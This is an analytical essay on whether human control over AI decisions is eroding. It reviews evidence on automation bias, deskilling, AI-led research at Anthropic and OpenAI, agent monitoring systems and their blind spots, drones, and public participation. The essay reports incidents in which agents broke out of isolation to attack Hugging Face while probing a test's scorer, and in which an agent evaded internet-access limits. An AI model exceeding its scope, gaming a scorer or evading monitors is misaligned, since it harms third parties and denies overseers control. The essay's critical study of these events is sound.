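People do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of default judgments, in which a court rules for one side because the other has not responded. Unassisted reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every legal requirement they checked. Reviewers who used the assistant matched it on most requirements and sometimes outperformed it. They followed some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of them. This result differs from the pattern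 in the 2024 meta-analysis, where adding a weaker human to a stronger machine usually reduced accuracy. The difference may be because each recommendation concerned a single requirement, which is much less to check than a whole program.

People can also come to rely on a machine less over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The judges evidently kept their power to refuse, but this doesn't show that they used it well, since the tool may have been right more often than they were.

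None of these studies traces where a person's choices come from, which is needed to tell whether machines determine them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer. It classified the logged decisions of teams in which a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments. In the first experiment, the person made 178 of the 467 decisions. Of these, 56% used an idea from the AI agent leading the team, but only 6% used a finding or correction from it. The lead agent used the person's ideas in 19% of its decisions. The 56% figure doesn't prove that the agent determined the person's choices, because a scientist can adopt a suggestion after thinking hard about it. To test for that, the log would also need to record which suggestions the person considered and rejected.

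### What routine use does to unaided skill

People who can catch a machine's mistakes may lose that ability by using the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI polyp detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6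 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload could account for the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after statistical adjustment, and that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking.

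The examinations with AI give a further reason for caution. Using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the assisted rate should have risen. Either the patients or the workload had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive with the machine as well as without it. Budzyń and colleagues instead draw the lesson that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if AI has already affected the doctors who perform the unaided examinations.

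*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial published in June, reached another result. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations in a fixed order: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
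|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group improved by a statistically significant amount while using the AI. Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was taken away. The experienced doctors had not gained significantly from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it and had little to unlearn. The trial could also have missed a modest decline, because its estimate for them was imprecise and some of the trainees did few examinations in the last phase.

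Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline among the Polish doctors may therefore have been a temporary loss of attention rather than a loss of skill. This difference is important for the claim that people could never take decisions back, since attention might return within weeks while lost skill requires retraining. But it makes little difference to control while AI is in use, because a doctor who looks less carefully when the machine usually finds the polyp will miss what the machine misses, even if her attention would return quickly without it.

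Doctors who learn with AI from the start are a separate case. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported better quality measures in later examinations by doctors who had trained with AI. The study had six endoscopists, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

### The claim that oversight weakens the overseer

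*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses such findings to make a general argument about AI agents. It is a position paper that reviews other people's research and proposes remedies, and it contains no experiment. Mitchell and Ghosh were also among those who argued in 2025 against developing fully autonomous agents.

Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent asks its user to approve one step after another, the user gradually stops reading the requests. The user also does less of the underlying work and so becomes worse at judging it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the operator must step in when the machine fails but gets out of practice while it runs reliably.

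Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' approval. A tired user approves a fluent summary sooner than a detailed one full of doubts, so training could reward fluent summaries, which make the next user's review even shallower. This could happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

Of the separate steps, automation bias has a good deal of evidence behind it and fading skill has some. But the paper offers mostly indirect support for the cumulative claim that the same overseers catch fewer errors month after month because of the overseeing itself. That support includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Low brain connectivity during essay writing does not measure how many faulty plans someone would approve. The feedback loop is a hypothesis,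 and the paper presents it as a potential one. Researchers could test it directly by training one model on the approvals of rested reviewers and another on those of exhausted reviewers, then comparing how many errors fresh reviewers caught in each model's work.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while a long plan is still running. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't establish that people won't adapt. The example of the judges in Kentucky shows that habits of deference can weaken as well as grow.

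### Remedies and what they cost

One way to reduce overreliance on a machine is to have people make their own judgement before they see its recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 participants, who chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. In one version, participants decided first and could then revise their answer. In others, they had to wait for the AI's recommendation or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that are most effective at reducing overreliance.

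Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's also takes time. A reviewer who can check 120 decisions an hour would manage only 40 if she needed another minute to form her own view of each, and the machine would save her no work. An independent view also doesn't help much if it is often wrong. The people who judged hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own, and they might have defended those judgements against a machine that was right 73% of the time. Committing first is hardly practical for long tasks, since a programmer cannot write her own version of every program she reviews.

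Telling people afterwards whether they were right is a less intrusive approach. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave participants one session, a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the studies included a condition with feedback. When participants received explanations from the AI but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31. When they received both, the combinations did better by an estimated 0.30, though the interval included a small loss.

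The pattern makes sense, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing unless people learn how often such explanations mislead. But no study had varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so the comparison is correlational. Feedback is also scarcer in real work than in a laboratory. A bank, for example, learns which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

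Mitchell and colleagues list other measures, including enforced breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and known errors planted in the agent's output. If a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer knows that she needs a rest or more training. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to punish people. Reviewers may also learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones once the catch rate becomes a target. Without such checks, though, employers have to assume that review works. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate agents together with the people who review them, in which an organisation must either measure the reviewers' success rate or openly declare it as an assumption.

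### The experiment that would decide the matter

An experiment with 30 trials in one afternoon cannot settle whether human control lasts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that empirical work on oversight consists largely of controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. Research on teams has a similar gap. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) describes one group of 11 team studies, ten of which used teams formed just for the study.

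A decisive experiment would randomly assign workplaces, such as offices that assess benefit claims, to different arrangements and follow their teams for a year or more. In some offices, a person would approve each of the machine's decisions. In others, the person would commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's, or person and machine could each halt the other. A fourth group would let the machine decide and have people audit a sample of its decisions, and a comparison group would work without the machine.

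Researchers would plant errors of known seriousness and remove any that reviewers missed before they harmed a claimant. Airports already do something like this when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The planted errors would have to resemble the machine's own mistakes, including the silent ones, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

The experiment would be of manageable size. To detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 300 planted errors at the start and as many at the end. Thirty reviewers could each check ten of them per measurement. If one case in 50 contained a planted error, each reviewer would handle about 500 cases per measurement. The numbers would be larger if the experiment compared several arrangements or if reviewers in the same office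 shared habits.

A reviewer can spot an error and still be unable to do anything about it, so besides the catch rate, the experiment would have to record how often people overturned correct decisions, how long each reversal took and whether it came before the payment stopped. Occasionally, an office would also have to switch the machine off without warning and process the day's claims by hand.

If people caught fewer errors each month while approving just as many decisions and feeling just as sure, their control would have become nominal, as the argument from speed predicts. If the offices where each partner could halt the other did clearly better than those where a person merely approved, Lawless would have the evidence that his comparisons of oil companies could not provide. If reviewers kept catching most errors and reversing them in time, reserving such decisions for people would protect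 claimants in practice.

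## How far decisions have passed to machines in practice

Most figures from 2026 measure how much work machines do. Other evidence is needed to tell whether machines also make the decisions, and whether people could take those decisions back. If a program drafts every letter a law firm sends, and a partner rewrites or rejects the ones she dislikes, the partner still makes the decisions. A stock exchange's circuit breaker may halt trading only once in several years, but when it does, it decides for everyone in the market. People keep power over it because the exchange and its regulator can change the rules it follows.

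### AI research

Anthropic uses its Claude models to develop their successors. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index to track how much of this work Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the most important levels in between. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

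By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gets worse at arithmetic during training. At AL3, she chooses each experiment, and Claude writes the code and runs it. At AL4, she states the problem, and Claude chooses the experiments, runs them and reports a cause. Many small decisions have then passed to the machine, including which explanations to test, which odd results to ignore and when to stop looking. She can still reject the conclusion, but she has little reason to if Claude's report leaves out an experiment that pointed to a different cause.

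The rise may overstate the underlying change, because a task counts as led by Claude only once it crosses the line from AL3 to AL4. If much of the work was just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it above the line. The share of work also doesn't measure importance, since the choice of which model to train next may be one task among thousands.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models judged how automated each kind was.

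Anthropic therefore reported on itself, using its own product as the judge. A Claude judge may share the blind spots of the Claude that did the work and, for example, accept a log that exaggerates Claude's part. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and the lack of a standard method across companies. Having outside raters judge a small sample would partly address the problem. If they judged 300 random tasks and also found that Claude led about 26% of them, the sampling error would be only about five percentage points either way.

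Work records are a better basis than opinion for judging how far decisions have passed to machines. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

### Who watches 30,000 agents

Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. People cannot follow that many, so automated monitors do most of the watching. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed for August, this monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week and sends about 50 of the most serious to people.

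According to Business Today, the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about 50, or one in every one or two million. Because a machine selects those 50, reviewers see the worst conduct that the monitor detects but not what it misses.

Adding a random sample of the same size would hardly help to find rare faults. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a serious fault, people who read 50 random transcripts a week would expect to find one in nearly four years. Planted faults would be a better test. By itself, the low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

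### An outside assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its main estimates. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

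Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the findings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with the index, since Claude can lead a quarter of the work while people keep the part that most affects the next model.

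A faster pace makes it harder for people to make the decisions they still hold, even though it does not itself transfer any decisions to machines. If a company makes two years' progress in one year and its safety reviews take as long as before, each review covers twice as much change. This applies Wiener's point about speed to an organisation.

Outsiders have limited means of checking this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, but it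 still leaves the company to decide how much the public may know about a power that affects them.

### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the company's research priorities.

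Well-defined tasks are also the easiest to supervise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. A supervisor can check such work against the published paper, but has nothing similar to check against when a machine proposes which question to study.

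Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. This is more direct evidence about authority than a rating of who "leads", because it records something people did. However, it does not show whether they exercised control, such as by stopping a bad plan, or only helped, such as by supplying a missing file. The figure also covers only tasks that succeeded.

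OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It claimed to be "making strong progress" in a September blog post, quoted in The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If people then set only the priorities, they will depend on the machine's assessment of which priorities are promising. A fall in interventions would not show whether people had evaluated that advice or merely accepted it.

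### Software

Programmers have handed over even more of their work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, makes 2.6 million public commits (saved changes) a week on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 4.5% of all public commits there.

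Writing code is a separate step from deciding to use it, and The Next Web reports that the second step, human code review, now limits how fast Anthropic can work. Anthropic describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a change takes five hours to write and five to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 5.5, and review grows from half of the total to about 91%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the change would still take five hours.

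A queue for review is a sign that human approval still counts, because a company that no longer waited for people would have no queue. It also means that review has not kept pace with the volume of code, which gives managers who want to go faster a strong incentive to shorten review. They can hire more reviewers, ask the existing ones to spend less time on each change, or let another model approve the routine ones. All of these would shorten the queue, so its length cannot show whether people are still in control. Better measures would be the minutes a reviewer spends on each change, the share of changes that no person approves, and the number of faults that appear after release. The experiments on silent defects in agents' code suggest that the number of faults after release matters most.

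Mistakes in software are generally easier to reverse than mistakes in medicine or war, because programmers keep old versions and can often undo a faulty change within minutes. This becomes harder once thousands of later changes rely on the faulty one, because someone must understand the code well enough to separate them. If nobody on the staff has read most of the code, they may need the same machine that wrote the fault to choose which old version to restore.

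### Crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Air forces are developing uncrewed aircraft, known as "loyal wingmen", that fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force plans to spend more than $8.9 billion on them from fiscal year 2025 to 2029. The machine flies itself and may adjust its position or sensors, while a person in a crewed aircraft assigns its tasks. According to Boeing, its MQ-28 shot down a target drone in a test over Australia in December 2025 after an operator aboard a crewed radar aircraft authorised it to engage. Directive 3000.09 would not require an operator to approve each target.

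Much of the rest is still planned. The US Air Force plans to use its first wingmen mainly to carry extra missiles for crewed aircraft, and to give a later group more autonomy for missions such as electronic warfare. The US Marine Corps chose the makers of its first such aircraft only in January 2026. China paraded several designs in Beijing in September 2025, but the parade did not show which decisions their software is allowed to make.

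The five levels in NATO's standard for controlling drones describe how much of a drone a given controller can operate, from receiving its data at level 1 to flying, launching and landing it at level 5. A higher level gives the person more control, though it is easy to misread as giving the drone more authority.

The number of aircraft each person supervises limits that person's control over them. If each of four drones needs one approval a minute and the pilot takes 15 seconds to consider each request, the pilot has no time left to fly. China's two-seat version of the J-20 fighter may be a response to this problem, since the second crew member could manage the drones.

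The hardest decision comes when an enemy jams the radio link. Some concepts for these teams have the aircraft then complete its mission alone. If it flies home, it exercises very little authority. If it continues towards a target its pilot has already chosen, it carries out an earlier human decision, though the facts may have changed. If it may also choose a new target, the decision has passed to the machine, and a person cannot reverse it once the missile has hit. An air force that describes its drones as under human control should state which of these they will do when the link fails.

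### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, though nobody had given them that decision to make. OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation, and Hugging Face was not part of their test. METR's investigation in August found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

The agents were apparently still pursuing the task they had received. In the dispute between Wiener and Samuel, the incident is therefore strong evidence for Wiener's view that a machine can follow its instructions in a way its owner would have forbidden, though it is weak evidence that machines have developed aims of their own.

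The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that it found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but for at least a week after the attack ended it did not know that it needed to, much like Wiener's operator with a working off switch. It did not meet the definition of effective control, because it did not understand the agents' decisions in time and could not reverse the intrusion afterwards.

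Hugging Face was in a worse position because it could defend its systems but had no say over how OpenAI ran the test. The companies and people affected by an AI developer need it to control its agents, and they also need some means of checking the developer.

### The pauses of August and September

AI companies paused some of their work afterwards. OpenAI paused some training after discovering the hack, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives further details, and Anthropic described similar steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

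| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced by 25 September | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

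Accounts differ on what led OpenAI to pause training of its top AI models in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

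These pauses were costly, and they count against any claim that people had already lost the power to stop. One company chose not to release a new model from which it expected large revenues. The agents did not prevent the pauses, whereas a more capable system would do so in the abrupt scenario.

But the companies mainly stopped work on models still in development, which no hospital or bank depended on yet. Stopping a system already in everyday use is harder, because other people's work stops with it. The first round of pauses also failed to solve the problem. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and just over three weeks later another agent broke its limits. Switching a machine off gives people time, but they still have to find out what went wrong before they switch it on again.

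A pause of a few weeks is also too short to test the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, because rivals gain little in that time. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, it would mainly change who leads. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training a series of unreleased models between July and October, the last in September or October. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. METR's comparison goes back to October 2025, so it cannot be used to tell whether Anthropic slowed after that call, but the company evidently did not stop. No outside body had ordered any of the pauses, and the White House accord that followed is voluntary, so the power to stop remained with the companies' managers.

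### What large companies disclose

Managers elsewhere rarely mention the issue in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, comprising the top 100 by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They looked for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in their Delphi study. One of these is loss of human agency, which includes delegating key decisions to AI.

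Four of the top 100 companies, all in the information sector, acknowledged that risk. None of the 100 smaller companies did, so the estimated share among the largest 1,000 is 0.4%, although the true share could be as high as 3.1%. By comparison, 41 of the top 100 acknowledged the risk of discrimination. None of the 200 companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, although the Delphi panel had rated this among the most severe risks.

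Whether a company mentions a risk is not a reliable sign of whether it manages that risk. Discrimination probably appears so often because it is illegal in many countries and victims can sue. An employee who has slowly stopped making decisions has no such claim, and may not have noticed the change. Saeri and colleagues also note that several leading AI developers are missing from the sample because they are not listed on a stock exchange. Anthropic planned to go public in November 2026, so it could appear in a later sample.

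The share of US companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely gave enough detail to connect a measure with a particular risk. An outsider therefore cannot tell which companies keep staff who could do the work without AI. Requiring disclosure might also change how companies behave. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a study that Saeri and colleagues cite.

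### What would show that a transfer had become irreversible

An organisation like the hospital group that could not drop its scheduling software can test whether it depends on the machine by switching it off for a day under safe conditions. One bad day would be weak evidence of dependence, because staff may simply be out of practice. The evidence would be much stronger if they failed again after retraining, or if the organisation dared not run the test.

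METR's estimates allow a rough calculation for AI research. If Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and AI accounts for about 80% of that 0.9 increase, progress without AI's added contribution would run at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. On these uncertain figures, if people took back the work, Anthropic would lose most of its recent acceleration but still progress slightly faster than it did before October 2025. The commercial loss would be large, but Anthropic could still do research.

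The calculation assumes that the staff can still do the tasks that Claude now leads. Anthropic could check this by having some teams work without Claude for a month each year and comparing their results from year to year. If those results declined steadily and assisted work showed no similar decline, that would show that the staff were losing the ability to do these tasks themselves.

A failed order to stop using a machine would be more direct evidence that a decision had passed to it. Suppose a regulator told a bank to withdraw a faulty lending model, and the bank replied that it could not process loans without it. If the bank could restore human lending in two weeks, the regulator could allow it that time. If the bank had no loan officers left and no other bank could take its customers, the regulator would have to tolerate the faulty model, and neither the regulator nor the bank would control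 the decision in practice.

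## The case for involving scholars and citizens, and what participation has achieved

Engineers, managers and government buyers make most of the decisions about how authority passes to machines. For example, a bank that dismisses its last loan officers makes its lending model very hard to overrule, usually without asking its borrowers first. Some writers want scholars from outside engineering, and citizens who will live with the results, to take part in these decisions. Several arguments support this, and they justify different kinds of involvement.

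### What designers miss

Engineers have to turn an idea into something measurable before they can build it. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review from Johns Hopkins and Northeastern universities, argues that this step loses parts of the idea. Its main example is vulnerability, which is part of every definition of trust between people. Designers of human-machine teams tend to replace it with risk or uncertainty, because they can express those as probabilities. A drone that fails on one mission in 100 has a failure risk of 1%, but that figure doesn't show that the pilot may die while the drone has nothing comparable to lose.

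The review describes an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which people worked with either a human or a machine. They sent as many messages about the task to machine partners as to human ones, but sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to humans. A designer who counted only task messages would think communication was normal.

Scholars from other fields may also notice effects outside the team. Akiyoshi cites an example from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on high-frequency trading, in which machines trade faster than people can. The New York Stock Exchange planned to put an antenna on the roof of its data centre, which would save members who paid for it half a microsecond by bypassing 260 metres of fibre-optic cable. Some trading firms had built their business on differences that small. The dispute came to involve the financial regulator, a local zoning board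 and nearby residents, and ended with a plan to restore the delay by adding a coil of cable. A sociologist would have asked who was making money from the extra length of cable, which an engineer focused on shortening it might not consider.

Outsiders can be right and still have no influence. Before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, some seismologists warned that a tsunami could disable a reactor's cooling system, but the plant's operator, TEPCO, did not act. Akiyoshi writes that the scientists were considered an untrusted minority. The example looks stronger in hindsight, because nobody keeps a list of warnings that came to nothing, but it suggests that someone should at least have to answer outside experts in writing.

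### Choices that expertise cannot settle

A city might use software to suspend benefit payments that look fraudulent. At a strict setting, it might wrongly suspend 100 honest claimants a month and miss 20 frauds. At a lenient setting, it might wrongly suspend 10 and miss 60. Engineers can estimate these numbers, but choosing a setting also requires judging how bad a wrongful suspension is compared with a missed fraud. The lenient setting would spare 90 honest claimants and let through 40 more frauds, so it is better if a wrongful suspension is more than 0.44 times as bad as a missed fraud (40 ÷ 90). Knowing how the software works gives nobody special authority to make that judgment, or to decide whether the software should suspend payments itself or only recommend it.

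A real dispute of this kind arose in the United Kingdom in 2020, when the authorities cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to help set grades. The algorithm adjusted pupils' grades to fit their school's past results. According to Akiyoshi, it systematically lowered the grades of pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. A statistician could measure how closely the new grades matched those of earlier years, but statistics couldn't settle whether an able pupil at a weak school should get a lower grade to achieve that match.

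This argument is a reason not to leave final decisions about values to engineers, but it is not a reason to give those decisions to citizens' panels. Elected legislatures also make value choices, and they have a stronger claim to represent everyone.

### A say for those who bear the risk

The case for giving affected people a say is clearest at Hanford, a site in Washington State that made most of the plutonium for America's nuclear weapons. Between 1944 and 1957 it released radioactive iodine into the air, although its operators had documented the risk of thyroid disease. Official secrecy kept people living nearby from objecting. In *The Hanford Advisory Board*, Sager and Zakaras (2014) call this bureaucratic domination, because officials had wide discretion and the interests of the people they affected did not constrain it enough. This is close to Pettit's idea of domination, and it applies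 equally to officials who exercise their discretion through software.

Sager and Zakaras distinguish three reasons for public participation. Citizens may have information that improves a decision, they may need to defend themselves against the people making it, and involving them may help an agency avoid lawsuits and protests. An agency that cares only about avoiding protests may set up a panel that makes its decisions look legitimate but doesn't change them. Participation can reduce domination only if participants can evaluate the agency's plans and have some way to challenge them.

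Deciding how much influence each group should have is harder. The mediators who designed Hanford's citizen board gave Oregon seats because the Columbia River could carry contamination there, but they did not explain why Oregon should have two seats and local governments seven.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms have invested in it and other systems rely on it, so change is slow and expensive.

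Akiyoshi's account of the Boeing 737 Max fits Collingridge's dilemma well, though she does not mention him. In the 1960s Boeing gave the 737 short landing gear so that staff at small airports could reach the cargo hold without special equipment. Decades later, more efficient engines were too wide to hang in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher, which made the nose tend to rise. A new airframe would have needed long and costly certification, so Boeing instead added the software that later forced two planes into fatal dives, and did not tell pilots that it existed. The 1960s decision to make cargo easier to load thus helped determine how much authority a machine would have over pilots fifty years later.

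No citizens' panel in the 1960s would have foreseen that, which limits the argument for early involvement. People who take part early know as little about distant effects as the designers do. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct. An early panel can ask for this, for example by insisting that a hospital keep staff who can work without its software. The panel then needs to meet again once the effects are visible.

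An algorithm is easier to abandon when there is a working alternative. The British government dropped its exam algorithm within days of publishing the main school-leaving results, partly because schools had already submitted teachers' own assessments.

### Trust that good design cannot supply

Akiyoshi defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party under risk and uncertainty. She considers Durán and Jongsma's proposal for trusting software whose workings nobody can follow, which is to judge it by how it behaves, much as people judge each other. Testers would compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data, try it under varied conditions, examine its record and consult experts.

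She accepts that this may be enough for the people who use a system but doubts that it is enough for everyone else, because different groups judge by different criteria. Doctors may care most about a diagnostic system's accuracy, insurers about its cost, and hospital technicians about fitting it into their routines. Workers who expect a machine to make them redundant will not trust it more because it passed its tests.

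Institutions outside the team can also expose a failure. In 2020 police in Chicago accused Michael Williams of shooting a neighbour, based on evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones, AI and human analysts to locate gunfire. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case because the evidence was weak. Akiyoshi uses the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander's term "societalization" for the process that can follow, in which news coverage turns a problem that specialists had treated as their own into a public crisis. Politicians may then regulate if doing so serves their interests. On this account, trust in human-machine teams depends on courts, journalists and regulators as well as on a clear display or an explanation of the output.

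Akiyoshi wants developers to engage with workers, academics and the media, and expects this to help secure trust. But trust is only desirable when a system deserves it. The public was right to distrust the exam algorithm, and a consultation that reassured pupils would have made things worse. Akiyoshi's review is not independent support for Lawless's view that open debate makes autonomous systems safer, because he was its handling editor and had previously written with her.

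### Two nuclear clean-up boards

Lawless's long-running test case for that view is the boards of local people that the US Department of Energy set up to advise on cleaning up its weapons sites, after the scale of contamination there became public in the 1980s. The department preferred boards to seek consensus but let each choose its own rules. In *The Reduction of Risk Perception*, Lawless and Whitton (2006) counted four boards that sought consensus and five that decided by majority, and called this a natural field experiment. They concentrated on the two sites with the largest budgets, Savannah River in South Carolina and Hanford.

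| | Savannah River | Hanford |
|---|---|---|
| How the board decides | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Members | Up to 25 | 37 in 2014, including 5 from government agencies |
| Motions or recommendations on high-level waste by autumn 2005 | 29 | 14 |

The department appoints the Savannah River members, who come from South Carolina and Georgia. At Hanford, local governments, tribes, unions, environmental groups and others nominate people for reserved seats, and the department has final approval. Both boards advise on high-level waste, the most radioactive residue of weapons production, which the sites store in underground tanks.

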